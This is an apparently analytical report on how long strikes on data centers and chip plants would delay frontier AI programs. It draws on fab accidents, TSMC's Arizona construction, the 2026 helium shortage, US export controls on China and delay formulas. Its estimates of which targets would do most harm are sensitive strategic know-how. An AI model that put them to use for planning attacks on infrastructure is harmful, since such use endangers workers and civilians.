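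In October 2020 a three-day fire at Nobeoka in Japan brought down part of a fab that made audio chips for Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM). According to Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant*, the company only began clearing debris from the worst-hit floor about six months later. In February 2022, 16 months after the fire, it had still not decided whether to rebuild (Strata-gee, 2022). By then other manufacturers were making some of its chips. AKM had less reason to hurry than TSMC would, so its delay was partly a business decision, but the months spent making the ruin safe are harder to avoid.

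An attack would also slow repairs in ways these accidents did not. SK Hynix was able to take machines from Korea because only one of its plants had burned. If several plants were damaged together, they would all need the same spare machines and repair crews. Foreign engineers might refuse to work in a war zone, and the attacker could strike again, as Ukraine did at Bryansk.

### Building a fab in Arizona

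TSMC's Arizona campus shows how long a leading-edge plant takes to build in a new country, even with plenty of money and government support.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | First machines | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | By December 2022 | Planned for late 2026 | Planned for second half of 2027 |
| Third (2 nm and newer) | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by 2030 |
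| Fifth | December 2026 | No date | No date |

The work goes through five stages, which partly overlap:

1. Site: TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and spent about a year on plans and preparation before construction began.
2. Building and clean room: the first machines arrived 20 months after the start of construction. More than 10,000 construction workers had helped to build the site by then, according to TSMC (2022).
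3. Tools: crews install the machines and connect them to power, gases, chemicals and very pure water.
4. Qualification: engineers run test wafers until the line produces usable chips consistently, and customers test their own designs on it. Each complete test takes months.
5. Yield: this is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and engineers raise it by finding and removing the causes of defects.

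A fab running at full volume can still deliver few working chips if its yield is low. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI dies, so it produces about 18 working dies at a 30% yield and 42 at 70%. TSMC has already reached yields in Arizona comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, including two years after the first machines arrived. The second will take nearly five years, though TSMC chose some of that delay. It finished the structure in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that machines would not start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC originally planned to begin production there in 2026, then in 2028. *TSMC's Fab 2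 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the company settled on the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

If the company keeps to that date, the second fab will need only about a year from first machines to volume production, half as long as the first took. TSMC now has trained staff and a working plant next door. But the building stage has not become shorter. The third fab will get its first machines about 29 months after groundbreaking, compared with 20 months for the first.

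TSMC builds faster in Taiwan. It broke ground on its first 5 nm fab there in January 2018 and was producing in volume in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first fab in Japan, which makes older types of chips, took about two years and eight months.

More money does not speed up construction much. In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said the company's investment that year would add little to its 2026 output and only slightly more in 2027, according to TrendForce. TSMC has since raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It began building its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, but the plant has no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

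### Memory and packaging plants

A memory fab takes about as long to build as a logic fab, though an experienced company building at home can be quick. SK Hynix resumed construction of M15X, its newest HBM fab, in April 2024 after a pause, and commercial production began less than two years later, in February 2026. The plan was to process about 40,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to Borecraft's *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix's HBM fab*. The plant would therefore need at least another year after opening to reach its planned output.

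Packaging plants should be somewhat easier to replace, because they work with coarser patterns and don't need EUV machines. Amkor broke ground on one in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production a little over two years later. TSMC began early construction on a packaging plant there in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) suggests a similar schedule.

A company can save time by converting an existing building. In 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Taiwan to use for packaging. After an attack, a government could look for similar buildings, leaving the machines and their qualification as the main causes of delay. Packaging might then return within a year or two, but a leading-edge fab could rarely be replaced this way.

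### Machines and the people who install them

Even a well-funded company cannot immediately buy the machines for a large new fab, because their makers plan production long in advance. TSMC's first Arizona fab uses equipment from suppliers including Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, and a delay at any one of them can delay the whole production line. At Naka, the late arrival of a single polishing machine delayed full recovery by weeks.

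ASML's EUV machines are the tightest limit. The company sold 44 in 2024. If a machine prints 2,000 wafer layers a day and each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, one machine can support about 3,000 wafers a month. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month would need about 33 machines, three quarters of ASML's 2024 sales. Replacing 300,000 wafers a month of lost capacity would take about 100 machines, or more than two years of sales at the 2024 rate, even if no other customer got any. Both layer figures are round assumptions. ASML has been expanding, so the wait would now be shorter.

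Chipmakers could shorten recovery further by diverting machines they had ordered for other projects. TSMC has a lot of equipment on order because it is expanding quickly. Sending that equipment to a damaged plant would restore old capacity sooner but delay planned growth. This approach works well when only one plant is damaged, but badly when ten need equipment at once.

Skilled workers are just as hard to find at short notice. In July 2023 TSMC warned that its first Arizona fab would not start production until 2025, because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help, and the fab started production in late 2024. The City of Phoenix says TSMC now employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. They could help train crews elsewhere, but they are a small fraction of the company's staff.

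If an attack destroyed Taiwan's chip plants, the people best able to rebuild them would be the staff who survived. Some would have lost their homes or joined the armed forces, and others might leave the country. Starting production abroad would also require engineers who know the process to go there. Losing experienced staff could therefore delay recovery more than losing a building, though no accident on record provides a way to measure this.

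### Helium and the Gulf war

Chip plants can also stop when supplies run out. Since February 2026, the war in the Gulf has disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers during processing because it carries heat well and does not react with other materials. Qatar is one of the world's main sources of the gas. By November the war had cut off about 30% of the world's supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

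Taiwan looked especially exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. China then tightened the market further by temporarily banning helium exports on July 10.

By mid-July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). In October, the US government added helium to its list of critical materials.

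Chip output does not seem to have fallen much, if at all. TSMC's second-quarter revenue was probably about NT$1.27 trillion ($39.6 billion), based on its monthly reports (Qin and Yang 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). That is about 36% more than a year earlier. Higher prices can hide a small drop in production, but Broadcom's TPU shipments also grew rapidly in the third quarter, which would have been hard if its suppliers had been short of an essential gas.

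Chipmakers also kept working in 2022, when the Russian invasion closed two Ukrainian companies that supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. They had stocks and found other suppliers. Chipmakers can usually outbid other buyers because such gases make up a tiny part of the cost of a chip, but this helps only while someone still has gas to sell. The Gulf war left 70% of the helium supply in place, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a complete loss or during a blockade that stopped every delivery to Taiwan.

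### Estimates for three degrees of damage

The ranges below are judgments based on these cases, and they are less certain for more severe damage. They cover the time until a plant returns to its old output, assuming nobody attacks it again.

| Damage | Time to full output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brief stoppage, with building and machines intact | 3 days to 2 weeks | Taiwan's earthquakes |
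| Partial damage, with building intact and most machines usable | 3 to 6 months, perhaps a year at a leading-edge fab | Fires at Wuxi and Naka |
| Total loss of one fab | 2.5 to 4.5 years | Construction times in Taiwan and Arizona, clean-up at Nobeoka |
| Total loss of several leading-edge fabs | Perhaps 4 to 7 years | Construction times plus the wait for EUV machines |

The estimate for a brief stoppage is the firmest, because two of the earthquakes affected the same kind of fab that makes AI chips today. Recovery would take longer if the power stayed off, since it cannot begin without electricity.

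A partly damaged plant produces some chips while it recovers, so the time to full output overstates the loss. The Wuxi and Naka plants each lost roughly two months of output. Neither was leading-edge or had to replace an EUV machine. A fab that lost several EUV machines might wait a year for new ones unless another plant gave some up.

The lower estimate for the total loss of one fab is the time TSMC takes to build one in Taiwan, plus a few months to clear the site. The upper estimate is the three and a half years the first Arizona fab took, plus a year for clearing and planning. Rebuilding has some advantages over building a new fab elsewhere, since the owner already has land, customers and a proven process. If only the machines were lost and the building survived, recovery would more likely take one to two years, roughly in line with the UICC forecast and the time from first machines to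 production in Arizona.

No accident has destroyed several leading-edge fabs at once, so the last range is mostly a calculation. It adds the wait for machines, about one and a half to two and a half years, to the time for a single fab. The first rebuilt plants would open well before the last, and a government could reserve the early plants' output for AI.

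## China's AI developers under limits on chip supply

In October 2022, the United States began restricting which AI chips Chinese developers could buy. The restrictions affect these developers as an attack on chip plants would, but less severely. The developers kept all their existing chips, and four years later the best Chinese models are still less than a year behind the best American ones.

### Four years of changing rules

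The United States restricted sales to Huawei and some exports of chipmaking machines in 2019. Later controls cover AI chips, the machines that make them and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) traces these later controls up to mid-2025.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the best AI chips and many chipmaking machines to China |
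| October 2023 | Extends the ban to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips and to more machines |
| December 2024 | Adds HBM and further machines |
| January 2025 | Caps chip exports to most countries, but Washington drops the caps in May |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for Nvidia's H20, but Washington relents in July |
| January 2026 | Opens the H200 to case-by-case licensing |
| November 2026 | Restricts chip sales to foreign data centers, to stop Chinese companies from renting there |

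Nvidia responded to each limit by designing a chip that just met it. The A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but did arithmetic just as fast. After the 2023 ban, Nvidia offered the H20, which has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. When the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of it.

The H200 was a much larger concession. Its processing performance is almost ten times the limit, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that American customers not wait longer for their chips, that a laboratory in the United States test the exports, and that China receive at most half as many chips as American customers do. Tang and Tran (2026),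 in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expected the sales to ease Chinese developers' compute shortage in the short term.

Few of these chips reached the mainland. Exporters applied to sell 3.4 million, and Washington had approved more than 879,000 by May 2026, but the records list the approved chips as not yet shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sent its first H200s in August, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25, enough to buy about 70,000 chips at the H100's original price. In November, it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

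China had also not approved large-scale imports of H200s, which left around 600,000 of them in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology. The late-2026 shortage is therefore partly the result of China's own choice, not just American controls.

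### Stockpiles, smugglers and rented chips

The controls came in stages, so Chinese companies could buy hardware before it was banned. In the year between the first rule and the ban on the A800 and H800, they bought about 790,000 of the two chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which uses data from SemiAnalysis. They also stocked up on HBM just before the December 2024 ban.

A stockpile can hide the effect of a cutoff for a long time. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, trained the model underlying its R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It released R1 in January 2025, fifteen months after the United States banned exports of that chip to China, so R1's release does not show that the ban had no effect.

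Smuggling brought more computing power into China than the H20, Nvidia's main legal product for that market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had delivered chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the compute inside China. The H20s that China imported before the April 2025 restriction cost almost $18 billion and equaled about 220,000 H100s.

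Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. All the alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI scales this figure up because it assumes that most smuggling goes undetected. The other method multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese gray market by the chips each one sells. The two methods give fairly close medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about what investigators miss.

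Smuggling also grew as the rules tightened, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. More recent SemiAnalysis data suggest the total had passed a million by 2026.

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent time on one in another country instead of smuggling one in (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole*). The South China Morning Post's figure of about a million rented H100-equivalents is still the best estimate for 2026.

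The newspaper's forecast that this would nearly triple by the end of 2027 is probably out of date. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered chip exporters and overseas data centers to check whether their customers have Chinese owners. It also required new licenses for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters with sales under way have 90 days to get the licenses. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

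### What Huawei and SMIC can make

The controls on machines and memory are the closest peaceful equivalent of an attack on China's chip plants, because they limit how many chips the plants can make. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses older ones that print each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so Huawei's output is roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure looks too low, since Huawei's Horinger data center alone added about 40,000 H100-equivalents between May and August.

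Huawei's best chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's, which are five to eight times as powerful. The Hudson Institute expects the ratio to reach as much as 17 in 2027. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, mid-2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Huawei is reportedly testing an EUV machine and hopes for volume production in 2027. If it succeeds, the main limit on the quality of Chinese chips would begin to lift, though ASML took many years to turn a prototype into a reliable product.

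Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents on its soil at the end of 2025. Huawei's 2026 output would increase that by 8% to 20%, while the world's total grew by about 160% in a year. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so the true growth would be somewhat higher. Even so, this rough estimate suggests that without the leaks, China would have quickly fallen behind in compute if it had relied on its own plants.

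### Training with less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can keep up. The ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to close the gap.

A developer short of chips can invent better algorithms, as DeepSeek has done several times. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model it matched, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But a richer developer can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, so it is likely to find at least as many improvements.

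A Chinese developer can copy ideas that others have published or revealed. This saves research costs, but the developer still needs a new training run of perhaps three months to use a copied idea, and the leader can copy from its followers too.

The third way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This helps the follower much more than the leader. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, and about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

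In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation. Analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said distillation was not the only reason for the Chinese labs' efficiency. Nobody outside those labs can say how much of it comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

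### The gap in months

A common measure of the gap is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model of equal ability. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for this purpose. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. The Decoder reports UK AISI's estimates. Some figures in the table are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

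| Period | Models behind the American frontier | Gap in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2026 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, compared with o1 | Just over 4 | CNAS |
| Early 2025 | Open-weight models | 6 to 10 | UK AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
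| By mid-2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |

In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models were four months behind American ones, while CAISI found eight, partly because they used different tests. A model can do well on popular benchmarks, which its developer may have trained it for, and worse on unfamiliar ones. Percentage differences in score are even less informative. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small difference can represent months of work when both models are near the top of a test.

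In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had probably caught up with the newest American models in some skills but not in others. It beat them at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports. But the British and American AI institutes found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at finding and exploiting software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

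By November, estimates of the American lead were rising again. Dan Wang, a writer on China's economy, puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that it may reach nine months because of the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is well within the range of the past four years, so it is too early to call this a break in the trend.

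### How much of the gap the controls explain

Some Chinese developers blame the controls. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to IFP. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". These are informed opinions, but developers whose models trail also have a reason to blame a foreign government.

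A simple calculation tests whether compute could account for the gap. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can train an equally good model about 15 months after its rival (log 10 ÷ log 6 years). That is twice the gap that Epoch AI measured. If distillation and copying also cut the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, it has 3.3 times too little compute and the lag falls to eight months, close to what CAISI found.

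The close match is partly luck, because "several-fold" could mean two or five, and a slower rate of algorithmic progress would lengthen the lag. But it shows that the compute shortage is large enough to explain the whole gap, and that something else must have been making up for part of the shortage.

The controls did not cause all of that shortage. Chinese models were already behind in 2023, when developers could still buy the H800 for most of the year. American companies also had far more money. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and Wang points out that American labs earn more revenue. MiniMax and Zhipu AI would not have matched Anthropic's spending even without the controls. Liang's remark about money is more convincing for DeepSeek and for large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each of which received approval for 75,000 Nvidia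 chips.

Talent is harder to separate from compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Wang notes that Chinese researchers also move to America because they get more compute there, so the chip shortage causes part of the talent gap.

The license applications give some idea of how many chips China would have bought. If Chinese developers now have access to about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, the 3.4 million chips that exporters applied to sell would raise their compute by about three quarters. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that increase is worth just under four months of algorithmic progress. The effect might be smaller, because exporters may have asked for more than they could sell and legal chips would have replaced some smuggled ones. But four years of unrestricted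 buying would have added far more compute than one round of licenses.

On this evidence, the controls probably explain about half of today's gap, though a third or two thirds is also plausible. Money, talent and an earlier American start explain most of the rest. Distillation keeps the gap smaller than the difference in compute would suggest.

The next year should show more clearly how much leaks have helped Chinese developers keep up. In November 2026 Washington moved against overseas rental while OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distill, and Chinese progress is slowing as a result, according to a Reuters report relayed by BFM.ru (2026). If the gap grows well beyond nine months during 2027, leaks were a large part of what kept it small. If it stays the same, Chinese developers are better at saving compute than most analysts think, or have found new leaks.

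### Why destroyed plants would be different

Chinese developers could get around the export controls through smugglers and foreign data centers only because TSMC was still making Nvidia chips by the million. If an attack had destroyed TSMC's plants, smugglers would have had only second-hand chips to sell, and the owners of those chips would have guarded them more closely. A complete cutoff would therefore probably delay AI developers more than the controls have delayed China's.

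Chinese companies also had time to prepare. Washington debated most of its rules in public, and even the rushed rule of November 2026 gave exporters 90 days. A surprise attack would leave the victim with only the chips it already had in stock. A government that took the risk seriously could stockpile chips beforehand, though developers would be reluctant to leave them idle.

The export controls also left China's own chip plants intact. SMIC kept its buildings, its staff and the machines it had already bought, so Huawei could keep improving its chips and raising production. The controls slowed the growth of Chinese production, whereas a strike on the plants would also remove existing capacity and disperse the engineers who run it.

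China was also not under attack, and its government did not act as if it faced an emergency. It turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s to protect its long-term industrial policy. A country that had just lost its chip plants would be unlikely to refuse them. China also left its chips divided among many competing companies. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether Beijing can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the largest American training runs. Doing so would give China's leading developer several times as many chips without increasing the country's total. The threat of falling far behind might lead Beijing to do this, and an attack almost certainly would.

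With limited chips, Chinese developers could still learn from American ones by copying their ideas and training on their models' answers. An American program cut off from Taiwan's plants would have nobody ahead of it to learn from, though it would start with far more chips than Chinese developers have. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, while Wang puts it at seven to one.

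A program's delay is how far it has fallen behind where it would have been without the disruption. For China under the controls, that is perhaps three to five months so far. China's gap in months with the United States is a different measure because it also depends on American progress. It would have widened if American progress had sped up, even if Chinese progress had not slowed.

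## How long each kind of strike would delay a frontier program

A strike on data centers removes compute that a frontier program already has, while a strike on chip plants removes compute it was expecting. Which strike delays the program longer depends mainly on how much more compute it needs. Losing the data centers causes the longer delay if the program needs hardly more than it has today, but losing the plants causes a far longer one if it needs ten times as much.

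### What lost chips cost in months

Suppose that a country's stock of compute is S0 on the day of the attack and would have grown at a steady rate g. After t years it would have reached S0·e^(gt), of which S0(e^(gt) − 1) would have come from new chips. The attack destroys a share d of the stock and cuts the flow of new chips by a share c. The country then has

S(t) = S0[(1 − d) + (1 − c)(e^(gt) − 1)].

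The first term covers the chips that survived, and the second covers the new chips that still arrive.

Without an attack, a program that needs k times today's stock would have waited (ln k)/g years. Setting S(t) equal to k·S0, solving for t and subtracting that original wait gives the delay:

delay = [ln(1 + (k − 1 + d)/(1 − c)) − ln k]/g.

The formula assumes that growth would have been steady and that no chips wear out. It also assumes that the cut in production lasts, but that the surviving production keeps growing as fast as the whole industry would have. Finally, it assumes that buildings and power are ready for new chips and that the program keeps the same share of the country's compute.

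At the industry's recent pace, compute doubles about every nine months, so g is about 0.924 a year. The table gives the delay in months for three goals that the program would otherwise reach today, in nine months or in 30 months.

| Attack | As much compute as today | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Cut the flow by 90% for good | 0 | 22 | 29 |
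| Do both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cut the flow for two years, then return to the old growth path | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Cut the flow for two years, then restart at the old output | 0 | 20 | 23 |

Losing data centers causes less delay the more distant the goal is, because new chips soon far outnumber the ones destroyed. If a strike destroys nine tenths of today's compute, the country will be only 9% short by the time it would have had ten times today's compute. Losing chip plants causes more delay for distant goals, because those depend almost entirely on chips not yet made.

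Destroying 90% of both the existing compute and the supply of new chips delays the program by 30 months, whatever its goal. At every later date, the country would have a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and compute takes 30 months to grow tenfold. Destroying half of both delays the program by nine months, and destroying 75% delays it by 18. Going from 75% to 90% adds another 12 months, but the additional data centers would be the smallest and hardest to find.

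The last two rows assume the plants resume production. In the more favorable one, the repaired industry produces as much after two years as it would have without the attack, so the delay to the tenfold goal drops from 29 months to 5. In the other, the industry restarts after two years at the output it had on the day of the attack, and the delay is 23 months. The actual delay would probably be closer to 23 months. Chip designs would have improved in the meantime, but rebuilding the old plants would have used up most of the available machines and engineers.

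Two years is also optimistic if several leading-edge fabs are total losses, since accidents and construction times suggest four to seven years. A five-year cut would delay every goal in the table as much as a permanent one, because the program would reach even the tenfold goal just before the cut ended. Published guesses vary much more widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

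The formula overstates how long a plant strike would delay near-term goals, because it assumes that chip deliveries stop at once. A chip takes about seven months to get from logic die to data center. If a strike hit only the logic fabs, chips with finished logic dies would still arrive, and the stock would grow to about 1.7 times its old size before the shortage began. Doubling compute would then be delayed by 11 months instead of 22. The delay in reaching ten times the compute would barely change, at 28 months.

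### Adding better algorithms

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute, but losing chips also slows the experiments that produce them.

A program whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year and whose algorithms improve sixfold, the rate Epoch AI found, would have about 15 times its present effective compute in a year. The next table shows how many months late it would reach that level. The first column of delays counts only the 2.5-fold rise in physical compute. The second assumes that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year whatever happens to the chips. The third slows that improvement according to Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with research labor unchanged.

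| Attack | Physical compute only | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow down too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cut the flow by 90% for good | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| Do both | 30 | 10 | 27 |

The plant strike still causes the longer delay, but it is now about twice as long rather than six times. Its effect builds up slowly, so researchers can run experiments on existing chips for most of the first year. Striking both targets is far worse than striking either alone because experiments are short of computing power from the first day and new chips don't replace the lost ones.

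The third column is the most realistic, though its figures may still be too low, because a program that lost chips would also lose some of its AI researchers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. A program that loses nine tenths of its stock and flow has a lasting tenfold disadvantage, so this estimate provides a rough check on the table's range of 10 to 27 months, and it falls within that range.

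The effect of a plant strike depends heavily on how much AI progress comes from software. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that better software and more compute have each produced half of recent progress. If so, a program that got no new chips but kept improving its software at the same rate would progress half as fast, so a goal one year away would take two years. Forethought also simulates a case in which AI has automated AI research and compute stays constant. Each software improvement then adds research labor, which helps find the next improvement.

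A program whose chip suppliers were destroyed but whose data centers survived would be much like the one Forethought simulates. If each gain in software is enough to produce the next, the program could keep accelerating without new chips. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress would slow down. Nobody knows which is true. The answer matters more for strikes on plants than for strikes on data centers, because only strikes on plants would leave the AI systems that do the research running.

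### A simulation of the two choices

The most detailed public attempt to answer the question is a 2026 quantitative model that simulates strikes on American and Chinese AI compute. It starts with the amount of effective compute needed to train a particular kind of AI, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It then calculates the delay as how much later the attacked country would reach that amount with the strike than without it.

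The model takes the growth of the world's compute from AI Futures Project's 2025 *Compute Forecast*, in which the total grows 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. The forecast has held up fairly well, since the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. The model uses Epoch AI's data for each country's share and for how compute is spread across sites. It gives China about 14% of the world's compute and lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike, because it assumes Washington will have partly closed off China's legal imports, smuggling and rentals.

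The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how two earlier models of AI software progress work. Both split AI research into many tasks and estimate the share that AI can do. That share, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers, determines how much research gets done. A growth equation then converts research into more efficient software. Economists call this type of equation semi-endogenous, meaning that it assumes ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research.

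In the strike model, the user can change how much of the national chip stock the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks the chip plants, whether it keeps striking, and whether the victim's government gives the surviving chips to one lab. These choices produce three sizes of attack.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50% to 90% of present compute | Very little delay |
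| Minimal, plants | The main logic and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak, which declines more slowly as the goal gets closer |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

The author estimates that an extensive attack would delay AI by roughly one to five years. This agrees reasonably well with the simple formula, which gives a delay of one to eight months for a 90% attack on the stock and up to 29 months for a 90% attack on the flow. The two methods also rank the attacks the same way, which is reassuring, but both rely on the assumption that compute grows fast, so they could both be wrong for the same reason.

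None of the scenarios stops a determined state for good. New clusters replace old ones, the government can concentrate the surviving chips, and algorithms keep improving. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues of MAIM that, as algorithms, chips and multi-site training methods improve, developers will eventually be able to advance the frontier without big data centers, leaving an attacker much less to target.

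The model's estimate that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, counting both data centers and plants, is meant to be conservative, but it is probably too low for the United States. Half of American compute is spread over perhaps 50 to 100 sites, and destroying 90% would require hitting many more because the rest is in smaller sites. The model also puts the number of plants at no more than ten, whereas TSMC alone has four leading-edge logic sites and 11 packaging plants. Several dozen targets is more plausible for an American attack on China, though the number of Chinese sites is so uncertain that this is little more than a guess.

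The paper argues that a Chinese first strike on the United States is almost infeasible. China would have to hit more targets, much farther away, with a military less able to fight overseas. It would also lose the Nvidia chips that it buys or smuggles, and an American counterstrike could leave it further behind. These are good reasons to doubt a strike on the American mainland, but they apply less well to Taiwan's plants, which are close to China and make most of the chips for American data centers.

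A delay caused by a strike may also be less useful than an equally long delay reached by agreement. The victim would probably move its program into protected sites under military control and work on AI that could defeat the next attack. If the attacker wanted more time for AI safety research, it would have pushed its rival into the kind of project where such research gets the least attention.

### Why plant strikes work best early

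A strike on chip plants can't delay a goal that the program can reach with chips it already has or will soon receive. In the simulation, the delay from plant strikes is longest while AI is still immature, then levels off at about the time very powerful models appear. By then the program has installed most of the chips it needs.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which models negotiated pauses, includes an equation that can be used to make a rough estimate of the delay from a strike. In the model, a leading developer working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Research also becomes ten times as productive along the way, so half of the total progress comes in the last three months. These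 figures are illustrative assumptions, and the paper does not apply them to strikes. Applying the equation to the same three attacks gives the following delays.

| Attack | 18 months before the goal | 3 months before the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 2 months | 2 months |
| Cut the flow by 90% for good | 8 months | 1 week |
| Do both | 15 months | 5 months |

The plant strike, which was four times as effective as the data center strike, becomes almost useless. Even the one-week delay is an overestimate, because chips already in the pipeline would keep arriving for months. Striking both also loses two thirds of its effect, but it still delays the program much more than striking data centers alone, because with the plants intact the program would replace a good part of its lost compute within those few months.

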